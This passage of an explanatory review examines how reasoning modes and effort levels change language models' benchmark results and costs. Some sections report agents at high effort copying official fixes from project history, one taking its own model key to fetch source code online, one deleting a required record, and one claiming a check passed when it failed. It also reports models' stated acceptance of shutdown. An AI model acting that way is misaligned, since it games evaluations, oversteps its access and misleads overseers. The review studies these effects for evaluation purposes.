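| Benchmark | Content | Qwen3-235B, off | Qwen3-235B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 24.7 | 81.5 | 20.2 | 72.9 |
| MATH-500 | easier competition mathematics | 91.2 | 98.0 | 88.6 | 97.2 |
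| ZebraLogic | logic-grid puzzles | 37.7 | 80.3 | 29.2 | 88.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 35.3 | 70.7 | 31.3 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 62.9 | 71.1 | 54.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | exam questions in many subjects | 89.2 | 92.7 | 85.7 | 90.9 |
| INCLUDE | regional knowledge, 44 languages | 75.6 | 78.7 | 70.9 | 73.7 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but the Qwen team averaged the scores from 64 attempts at each, and a gain of more than 50 points is far too large to be chance. The programming gain partly reflects a difference in the prompts. LiveCodeBench's official prompt includes an instruction to return only the program. The Qwen team kept this instruction with thinking off and removed it with thinking on, so the model with thinking off could not write out any working if it followed the prompt.

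An outside test of the much smaller Qwen3-4B, reported in *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), found a similar pattern. Thinking raised the model's score from 20.7% to 61.7% on AIME 2024, from 82.2% to 92.0% on MATH-500 and from 42.8% to 53.1% on GPQA Diamond. Its AIME responses averaged 11,596 tokens with thinking on and still averaged 4,636 with it off, so the 41-point gain on AIME is over a baseline that already included some reasoning.

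Thinking helps more with chained steps than with recall. A model that can multiply and divide can work out the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13. It can write that 7² leaves a remainder of 10, 7⁴ leaves 9, 7⁸ leaves 3 and 7¹² leaves 1. Since 100 is 8 × 12 + 4, the answer is the remainder for 7⁴, which is 9. But if training left no trace of an obscure eighteenth-century official's birth date in the model's parameters, writing more tokens can't recover it and will only produce a more elaborate guess.

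Most knowledge questions fall between these two. Thinking can help a model recall related facts, rule out options or do a calculation. This is probably why GPQA Diamond gains 8 to 14 points and INCLUDE only about 3. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also reports that thinking seems to help with code but not with legal and medical questions, although it compares different models, so the evidence is weak.

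Thinking may also help more on unfamiliar tasks. *LiveFMBench* (2026) tests models on writing formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. Thinking tended to help more on tasks from 2025 than on older ones, perhaps because models had seen solutions to similar older tasks and could recall them. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because several of the pairs of thinking and non-thinking models were trained separately.

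A model must also be capable enough to benefit from thinking. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) tests how well models match English sentences with formulas in first-order logic. Thinking raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy by up to 6 points on two tasks that involve ranking candidate translations, but the smaller Qwen3-8B did slightly worse on the same tasks with thinking on.

### Following exact instructions

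IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing a certain number of words. These rules are easy to understand, but a single slip breaks them. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models on all the prompts with thinking off and on, keeping the weights and task wording the same. A prompt counts as passed only if the answer obeys every rule in it.

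| Model | Passed, off | Passed, on | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
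| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

All five Qwen3 scores fell, by 0.55 to 3.52 points, while the Hunyuan scores rose or stayed flat. None of these changes is strong evidence by itself. The largest, for Qwen3-1.7B, corresponds to about 45 prompts gained and 64 lost, which gives a McNemar p-value of about 0.08. The five Qwen3 results aren't independent tests, because the models are related and answered the same prompts.

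Whether thinking raises or lowers the score may also depend on how the model picks its tokens. Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. The Qwen team sampled at random, as it recommends, and reported that thinking raised Qwen3-32B's IFEval score from 83.2% to 85.0%. So it is unclear in which direction thinking changes Qwen3's average score on this benchmark.

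When thinking was turned on, 10% to 20% of prompts changed between pass and fail in the Qwen3 models, and 19% to 24% in Hunyuan. Greedy decoding removes most sampling randomness, so these changes are not the random disagreements that two ordinary runs would show. But some prompts must be borderline, and almost any change to the input could change their result. Repeating the test with thinking off and a trivial change to the prompt would show how many of the changes are specific to thinking.

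Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types of rule into three groups according to how Qwen3's scores had moved:

- "Planning" has five types, including the total number of words, the frequency of a letter and the first word of a particular paragraph. Thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points.
- "Precision" has nine types, including writing entirely in capitals, avoiding commas and ending with an exact phrase. The pass rate fell by 8.5 points.
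- "Neutral" has the other eleven, which rose by 0.6 points.

For Qwen3, this result is partly circular, because types of rules were assigned to the precision group if thinking had consistently lowered their pass rates. The labels also oversimplify. Rules about the number of sentences, paragraphs or bullet points require counting too, but they are in the neutral group because their scores showed no steady pattern.

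The Hunyuan models provide a fairer test because Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before applying them to these models. In all four, the planning group improved by 10.6 to 20.1 points and the precision group got worse by 5.3 to 9.6 points. This makes the split credible for IFEval, but both model families answered the same 541 prompts, so a different set of prompts would be a stronger test.

### Letters and images

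Language models receive text as tokens rather than letters, which makes spelling tasks awkward for them. Thinking might help by letting the model spell a word out letter by letter. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six tasks, including counting characters and recognising palindromes. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B's score for counting characters rose from 98% with thinking off to 100% with thinking on.

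Its score on palindromes fell:

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The test set has 800 strings, half of them palindromes. The reported figures imply that, with four examples in the prompt, thinking led the model to get 55 strings wrong that it had got right without thinking, and to correct only 2, so chance can't explain the fall. Nearly all the new errors were on true palindromes, where accuracy dropped from 91% to 77%. With no examples, thinking helped. Each example gave the answer directly after the question, which may have led the model to shorten or skip its reasoning. Larni and colleagues did not test this, but a user who adds such examples to a prompt should check that thinking still helps.

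Larni and colleagues also report that thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B, but this result probably doesn't measure the effect of thinking, because the runs with thinking on recorded an average of zero thinking tokens. With four examples, scores on four of the six tasks were also identical with thinking on and off.

Thinking also helps less if the model has misread a picture. *Thinking in Structures* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSI-Bench, a set of 1,000 questions about photographs of structures such as roofs, bridges and towers. A typical question asks the model to rank four beams by length or by height above the ground. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27.1% at low effort and 29.5% at high effort, compared with 91.6% for humans and about 13% for random guessing. If Gemini's two scores are treated as separate samples, chance could explain the difference. The separately trained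 thinking version of Qwen3-VL-30B scored 22.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary version.

The researchers read 100 of Gemini's reasoning traces and found that it often misjudged where a beam ended or mistook one part for another. Careful comparison can't rank the beams correctly if the lengths are wrong. The researchers had also shrunk the images to at most 512 pixels on the longer side, which probably made thin or distant parts harder to judge. High effort improved results on some tasks, such as judging angles to the ground, but results were mixed and sometimes worse on volumes and on questions that combine two views.

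Other visual tasks show larger gains. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that thinking raised Qwen3.5-27B from 53.4% to 67.0% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 52.0% to 64.4%. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B fell from 58.6% to 54.0%. Chance appears to be about 50% on this test, because the 9B model scored 49.0% on every run with thinking off, as a model would if it always gave the same one of two answers. The two larger models therefore went from barely better than guessing to moderately good.

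### Easy questions

A question can also be so easy that thinking adds little. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures this with two sets of questions. The easy set has 1,460 questions, such as how long a one-metre rod is in centimetres. The hard set has 550 puzzles of 11 types and 60 problems from two mathematics competitions.

| Model | Easy, off | Easy, on | Thinking tokens per easy question | Hard, off | Hard, on |
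|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 | 32.1% | 58.3% |

The contrast between the two sets is partly a result of how they were selected. Aggarwal and colleagues kept a general question in the easy set only if another model, Llama 4 Maverick, answered it correctly all eight times. They kept a type of task in the hard set only if Qwen3-1.7B with thinking beat Qwen3-235B without it by more than 10 points. The table therefore doesn't show how much thinking helps on an average question.

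It does show that "overthinking" often wastes tokens without lowering accuracy. All four models did slightly better on the easy questions with thinking on, although Qwen3 used around 1,600 tokens to do it. The models also thought longer for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Each irrelevant option in a multiple-choice question added about 42 tokens, and the models reasoned at length about questions with numerical answers even when they asked for a simple fact. When prompted not to overthink, the Qwen3 models used 23% fewer thinking tokens on the easy set with no loss of accuracy.

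### Distraction

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more thinking lowers accuracy, a pattern known as inverse scaling. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or lines of Python code, and asks how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always two.

With little or no thinking, Claude Opus 4 almost always answered simple questions correctly, even when the prompt included irrelevant probabilities or code. As its thinking budget increased, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probabilities and to about 80% with the code. It often reached the simple answer in its reasoning and then went back to the irrelevant material, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. With more thinking, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable with the probabilities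 and improved with the code.

Familiar wording caused a related problem. One question describes the birthday paradox, a well-known result about shared birthdays in a room of people, and then asks only how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on questions like this when they thought for longer, often because they recognised the paradox and tried to solve it. Adding irrelevant sentences raised o3's accuracy, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

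The most realistic task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. A model with some real data to reason from is evidently less likely to reason its way to a plausible but wrong theory.

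This is good evidence that distraction can cause harm, at least in Claude Opus 4, because the researchers varied the amount of thinking but kept the questions the same. They did so partly by telling the model to think very hard, with words such as "ultrathink", which might itself suggest that an easy question has a catch. But accuracy also fell in Opus 4's longer responses when the prompt mentioned no budget. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. The same researchers found no such decline on several standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant facts added to the questions.

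### Longer answers

Thinking can change the length of the final answer, and a long answer has more chances to break a rule such as a ban on commas. In Senthil Kumar's study, the Qwen3 models' answers averaged 11 to 67 words longer with thinking on. The median length rose only in the smallest model, so a minority of very long answers must account for most of the increase.

To test whether length explained the failures, Senthil Kumar kept only the pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 30%, then 20%, then 10%. The loss on precision rules shrank from 8.5 points to 1.6, 1.8 and 2.3 points, while the gain on planning rules stayed between 3.6 and 4.7 points.

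Length appears to account for about three-quarters of the loss, but that may be an overestimate. The check discards between 42% and 76% of the pairs, and not at random. If a model gets stuck and repeats one paragraph twenty times, its answer is long because something has gone wrong, and the check removes it. The measured loss would then shrink even if length itself did no harm. A better test would ask for the same length in both conditions and compare all the answers. Length also can't explain the palindrome result, because the answer there is a single word.

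Long reasoning can also lower a score by reaching the token limit before it finishes. In *DoubtLess* (2026), 13% of attempts on AIME 2025 reached the thinking budget of 32,768 tokens before the reasoning ended, and each of these scored zero. On GPQA Diamond, 0.3% reached a lower limit of 24,576 tokens. A tester who sees a lower score with thinking on should count the unfinished attempts before concluding that the model reasoned badly.

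### Second-guessing

A model may also find the right answer early, then bring in conflicting information and end up with a wrong one. Aggarwal and colleagues show examples of this on easy questions, chosen from cases where thinking made a reliable difference over 128 attempts. The examples don't show how often this happens.

Gema and colleagues found signs that longer thinking can do harm on logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out, for instance, who lives in which house from a list of clues. They collected five responses to each of 200 puzzles without setting a thinking budget and ranked them by length. The longest responses were less accurate than the shortest and contained more second-guessing and more testing of every possible arrangement.

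This comparison can't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A model that makes an early mistake will run into contradictions and keep searching, so the error may cause the longer reasoning. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, the results were much less consistent, and Claude Opus 4's score rose, fell and then recovered as its reasoning grew longer. Thinking also raised Qwen3's scores on the similar puzzles in ZebraLogic by 43 to 60 points. The evidence is consistent with models needing to think about these puzzles but thinking longest when they are stuck. The SSI-Bench results are ambiguous in the same way, because accuracy was highest on questions where models used a moderate number of thinking tokens.

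Some failures may begin before the model starts reasoning. Senthil Kumar took 156 cases in which Qwen3 broke a precision rule only with thinking on, and replaced some of the model's activations during prompt processing with those from the run with thinking off. In 52% of the cases, at least one such replacement restored the correct behaviour. This hints that thinking mode alters how the model processes the instruction, although the replacements would also have changed the reasoning that followed.

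Longer reasoning can also change answers to questions that have no correct answer. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off. As reasoning grew longer, the share of responses that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most other tests of this kind showed no clear trend. Sonnet 4 often expressed doubt about whether its stated preference was real, so its written answers are weak evidence about what it would do.

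### Newer models

The clearest cases of inverse scaling come from models released in the first half of 2025. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy rises steadily with effort on reasoning benchmarks and tool-use tasks, but earlier models also gained on those kinds of task. None of these newer studies gives current models the apple-and-orange questions, which would directly test whether inverse scaling persists.

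Thinking can still do harm on narrower tasks, as Qwen3.6-27B's palindromes show. Whether it does may depend a good deal on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for questions about sound whose accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. A version with an added penalty for overthinking reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. Claude or Qwen3 may write thousands of tokens, so the same training might not work as well for them.

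## Does a higher effort level keep improving results?

Most comparisons so far are between thinking off and thinking on. People who already have thinking on still have to choose an effort level, and a higher one usually costs more. Scores tend to rise from the lowest level to the highest, sometimes by a lot, but the last step up improves them less reliably. When a model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results over many steps, a higher level also changes what it does.

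### Eight models on four benchmarks

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on four benchmarks, varying only the effort level within each model. AIME 2026 (30 problems, ten attempts each) and GPQA Diamond (198 questions, four attempts each) consist of single questions. The other two benchmarks test agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks at a Linux command line, and the team used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involve fixing real software projects. The team ran each agent task once per effort level and left out the max level for the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5 because of the price.

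The table gives scores at the lowest effort level with thinking on and at the highest level tested. The SWE-Bench Pro scores come from a corrected version, explained below.

| Model | Levels | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low → xhigh | 75.7 → 96.7 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | low → xhigh | 89.7 → 97.0 | 65.2 → 74.2 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
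| GPT-5.6 Sol | low → xhigh | 96.7 → 99.7 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low → xhigh | 72.3 → 97.3 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | high → max | 86.3 → 90.7 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 54.5 → 43.2 |
| Inkling | low → max | 77.7 → 94.3 | 31.5 → 37.1 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | low → max | 65.7 → 90.7 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 54.5 → 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | low → max | 96.3 → 95.3 | 56.2 → 69.7 | 54.5 → 72.7 |

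Seven of the eight models gained on AIME. GPQA scores also rose, by 2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 23 for Inkling. For the GPT-5.6 models, the first step up in effort produced by far the largest gain on AIME. Terra went from 7.3% at "none" to 89.7% at "low", and the next three steps together added about 7 points. The agent results are less regular. With only 44 tasks, a SWE-Bench Pro score has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so most of the changes in the last column could be due to chance.

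Claude Sonnet 5 did better with thinking off than at low effort on three of the four benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench (75.3% with thinking off). This is probably because the "none" condition disabled thinking but apparently left Claude's separate effort control at its default, high, so "none" isn't one step below "low" for Claude.

### Gained and lost tasks

When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had failed before but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. At its highest level, each of the eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task that it had solved at its lowest. Sun and colleagues argue that a rising total can hide such losses from users, who get one run each and can't see what another level would have produced.

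But lost tasks are exactly what chance would produce. If the two runs are independent, the probability that a task looks lost is

P(apparent loss) = p(low) × (1 − p(high)),

where p(low) and p(high) are the model's chances of solving the task at the lower and higher levels. A task with an 80% chance at both levels looks lost 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time, and looks gained equally often. Even if the higher level raises the chance to 90%, the task still looks lost 8% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol's five gains and eight losses, a McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.58.

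Sun and colleagues acknowledged this problem and checked for it using DeepSWE, a separate set of 113 long software tasks whose makers had published four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as solved if at least one of the four runs passed. At every step up in effort, all five models they examined still failed at least one task they had solved at the level below, but at rates comparable to chance.

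Four runs per effort level can reliably show that a task was lost only if the model usually solves it. If a task has an 80% chance of success per run at both levels, it would look lost about 0.2% of the time under this rule. If the chance is 16%, the model has about a 50% chance of solving the task at least once at the lower level and about a 50% chance of failing all four runs at the higher one, so the task would look lost about 25% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 DeepSWE tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh (p = 0.36).

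Guessing adds to the problem on GPQA, where each question has four options. Between low and medium effort, Inkling gained 21 questions and lost 5, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. A question on which it guessed at random at both levels would appear lost 22% of the time, so about 23 such questions would produce five losses on average.

Limits on time and money penalize slow, expensive runs, which may explain some real losses at higher effort levels. Terminal-Bench stops an agent after a fixed time, and Sun and colleagues kept each model's limit the same at every effort level. On SWE-Bench Pro, a correct fix counted as a failure if the run cost more than $5.

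In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 each AIME 2026 problem five times with effort set to high and five times with no effort level in the request, which Anthropic documents as the same thing. Accuracy was 92.7% with the explicit setting and 91.3% without it, a difference well within chance. The explicit requests cost 15% more on average, and the 95% interval for the difference in cost excluded zero. Either the explicit setting has some undocumented effect, or 30 problems are too few for a reliable interval. Sun and colleagues measured 96.7% accuracy for the same model, effort level and problems, using a different prompt and a higher output limit.

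### Checking and looking up answers

Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in agents' transcripts and found that agents spent more of their steps checking their work at higher effort. When Sonnet 5 was itself the agent, its average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 at its lowest effort level to 12.3 at its highest on Terminal-Bench tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. Agents therefore often check more without changing the result. This doesn't show that checking is useless, because its benefit would appear in tasks that Sonnet 5 failed at the lowest level but passed at the highest, and neither group includes those.

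An agent's own checks can also miss errors. On one Terminal-Bench task about designing DNA sequences, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort level reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's test of that requirement. The low-effort run passed. On another task, GLM-5.2 did more checking at its max effort level than at its lower one, but it also rewrote a project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep.

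The most consequential change at higher effort was that agents looked for an existing answer more often. Developers have already fixed the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, and the original test environment includes project history that can contain the fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. In one example, it solved a task with reasoning off in 15 model calls for $0.19. On the same task at xhigh, it wrote its own fix, searched the history, found the official fix, copied it over its own work and confirmed that the two files matched. This took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

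For the corrected version, the team removed the history and restricted network access. GPT-5.6 Sol's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, as it lost eight tasks and gained none (p = 0.008). Its score at low effort fell only from 61.4% to 59.1%, so the 16-point gain from low to xhigh disappeared. The other seven models' scores at their top effort levels also fell, by 11 to 30 points.

The corrected scores may slightly understate what high effort can do. At xhigh, GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks. The restrictions blocked these attempts, but some of the effort that went into them might otherwise have gone into solving the problem.

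### The cost of tasks that every level solves

To isolate the cost of extra effort, Sun and colleagues looked at the tasks that a model solved at every level. On these, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most of the ratios they report are smaller. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 cost about three times as much per task at xhigh as at low, and GPT-5.6 Sol about two and a half times as much. The increase was steeper on the original SWE-Bench Pro, where Sol's average cost went from $0.27 to $1.24 per task and GPT-5.6 Luna's grew more than fivefold. On the corrected version, the highest level cost between 1.83 and 25.59 times as much as the lowest level with thinking on, across the eight models.

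Thinking tokens are only part of the increase, because an agent also sends its accumulated history back to the model at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the input. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and its input charges rose by a factor of about 3.5, from $0.17 to $0.60.

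The same mechanism can make the "none" setting expensive. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 5.4 calls at "low" and 21.5 at "none". The "none" setting saved the cost of thinking tokens, but input charges rose from $0.0021 to $0.0258, and the total cost was 4.58 times that of "low".

The user's waiting time may cost more than either. Sun and colleagues valued it at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage, and estimated how long each model takes to generate its tokens. Including this time raised GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per SWE-Bench Pro task at xhigh from $1.24 to $4.62. The higher figure assumes that the user sits idle while the agent works, but it leaves out the time the agent's commands take to run.

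### Starting low and escalating

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose running each task at the lowest level with thinking on, checking the result, and starting over at the highest level only if the check fails. They call this naïve laddering. They used their existing runs to calculate how it would have performed, counting the cost of both attempts whenever the first failed.

Laddering matched or beat the highest level for every model on every benchmark, but it can't do worse than that level, because it keeps every success of the low-effort run and adds every success of the high-effort one. The cost savings are more informative. The median saving compared with always using the highest level was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, laddering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. Kimi K3's success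 rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% and its cost fell by 30.5%. Four other models also succeeded more often but cost more, with DeepSeek V4 Flash costing 88.3% more.

Laddering means trying each task at low effort first and retrying at high effort only if that fails. If an attempt costs c(low) or c(high) and low effort succeeds with probability p(low), the average cost per task is c(low) + (1 − p(low)) × c(high), which is less than c(high) when p(low) is greater than c(low)/c(high). For example, if low effort costs a quarter as much as high effort, laddering saves money when low effort solves more than a quarter of the tasks. In practice the threshold is probably higher, because the tasks that fail at low effort tend to be hard and may also cost more than average at high effort.

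A second attempt helps at any effort level, so the team also used the DeepSWE runs to compare laddering with two tries at the same level. The second try happens only if the first fails, and a pass on either counts as success.

| Model | Two tries at low | Low, then xhigh | Two tries at xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
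| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

This table also contains the study's best evidence that higher effort helps agents. It covers 113 tasks with four runs at each level. For all four models, two tries at xhigh beat two tries at low by at least 20 points. Laddering gives GPT-5.6 Sol most of that gain for less than two-thirds of the price. Luna almost never succeeds at low, so the first step of the ladder adds very little.

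Laddering depends on a reliable way to check answers. The study used answer keys and the benchmarks' own tests, which most users don't have. Suppose low effort solves 60 of 100 tasks, and a weak set of tests accepts half of the 40 wrong answers. The user would believe those 20 tasks were solved and never retry them at the higher level. Sun and colleagues also asked the models to choose a level from the task description alone, which would remove the need for a check, but this was not consistently better than choosing levels at random.

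### Feature requests for a web application

Rails, a framework for building web applications, has its own benchmark for coding agents. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) compared each model's default effort level with the highest available. The agents had to add 20 features to an application called Fizzy, with three attempts at each. Every run uses the same agent software with a single command-line tool, and hidden tests grade the result (Ruby on Rails, *Rails is built for AI*).

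| Model | Levels | Solved | Cost of 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium → max | 35% → 53% | $150 → $398 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium → max | 18% → 28% | $45 → $221 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium → max | 0% → 27% | $1.69 → $29 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | medium → max | 10% → 20% | $158 → $782 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium → high | 28% → 23% | $175 → $191 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high → max | 32% → 32% | $548 → $1,146 |
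| Claude Opus 5 | high → max | 25% → 32% | $591 → $902 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | high → max | 12% → 17% | $23 → $33 |
| Grok 4.6 | high → xhigh | 15% → 17% | $254 → $395 |

OpenAI's models gained the most, but they also started from medium, while Claude started from high. The amount of extra reasoning differed more than these labels suggest. The change of level multiplied reasoning tokens per step by roughly three to eight for OpenAI's models, but added only about 60% for Claude Opus 5, 25% for Grok and 3% for Gemini. Gemini's small fall is therefore almost no evidence of how more thinking affects results. The comparison for Claude Fable 5.1 is more informative. At max, a typical run took 45 minutes instead of 23, and the model failed the same tickets on the same checks.

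Only Luna's gain is beyond serious doubt. Luna solved none of its 60 runs at medium effort and 16 at max, where it took 90 steps per run instead of 19 and ran the application's tests five times as often. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 21 solved runs to 32 would have a p-value of about 0.04 if all 60 runs were independent, but they aren't quite independent because each ticket appears three times. Claude Opus 5 solved four more runs, which could easily be chance.

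DeepSeek's figures come from a second test. In the first, its score appeared to rise from 12% to 37% at max effort. Kryukov and colleagues then read the transcripts and found that in 22 of the 60 runs, the agent had taken the key for its own model and used it to ask a web-search model for Fizzy's source code. Those runs accounted for 14 of its 22 successes. As on SWE-Bench Pro, much of the apparent benefit of higher effort disappeared once the agent could no longer look for the answer.

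### Steady gains and sudden drops

On CaveBench, a model sees seven pictures of the inside of a physical apparatus and has to work out what someone did to it from outside at each of six steps, getting all six right. Lin, Yang and colleagues (*CaveBench*, 2026) ran two models at three effort levels on the same 200 questions.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
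| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5% | 21.5% | 8.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's gain from low to high effort and Gemini's drop from medium to high are both too large to be due to chance. Lin and colleagues conclude that the benefit of effort depends on how well each model uses the extra deliberation. A simpler explanation for Gemini's drop is the token limit. Its first response was limited to 6,144 tokens, and at high effort it averaged 5,870, so many responses probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. When that happened, the model was sent a follow-up request for one at low effort. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 3,330 tokens at high effort, against a limit of 8,192. A fairer test of Gemini would give it a much higher limit.

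Scores can keep improving up to the highest effort level, but each added point can take more tokens. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of spatial tasks for agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 improved from 35.0% at low effort to 50.6% at max over 180 tasks. Going from low to medium added 4.4 points and used 28,300 more output tokens per task. Going from high to max added 6.1 points and used 105,100 more, nearly three times as many tokens per point.

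*SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests agents that run experiments and give a range for their answer, reports a much larger improvement. On 38 tasks labelled "physics-wrong", raising Claude Opus's effort level from the default to max increased the share of submitted ranges that contained the true value from 62% to 99%. The share at max was 93% when runs that submitted nothing were included. A score that penalises wide ranges also improved on the control tasks, so the agent wasn't just giving wider ranges everywhere.

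Other tests are too small to show whether results keep improving at the upper levels. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 analyse particle-physics data three times at each level. Low effort was clearly inadequate, with no session above 11% of an expert's score. The averages at medium, high and max were 36%, 49% and 38%, but the three medium sessions ranged from 8% to 89%. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on robot control, with 60 runs per level. The model succeeded in 58.3% of runs at medium, 51.7% at high and 65.0% at xhigh. The drop from medium to high is a difference of four runs.

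The size of the effect also varies between strong models on the same questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measures reliability over four attempts at each question. On its strictest measure, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.6% at high effort, 19.9 points above its score at low. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% at max, 2 points above its score at low, although it used about 20 times as many thinking tokens.

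### When the setting barely changes the thinking

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the effort level made little difference to the accuracy or reasoning length of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. They tested the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of short problem, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgments about causes. On arithmetic, the models used almost the same average number of thinking tokens at low and high effort.

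The models used more tokens on the kinds of problem that took people longer, with a correlation of about 0.89 at every effort level. Within individual kinds of problem, the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and again hardly changed with effort. Hu and Wang infer that training fixes how much a model thinks about a given problem, and that the effort level only sets an upper limit.

This would explain why effort does little on short arithmetic, where the models never come near a limit. But Hu and Wang note that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the effort setting didn't change the length of the reasoning, and on arithmetic it didn't. Their study also covers only one family of models. Sun and colleagues describe effort in nearly the opposite way for the models they tested. They compare it to a multiplier on computation rather than a limit, because higher levels used far more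 tokens even on tasks that low effort could solve.

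## Why can a strong baseline hide the effect of thinking?

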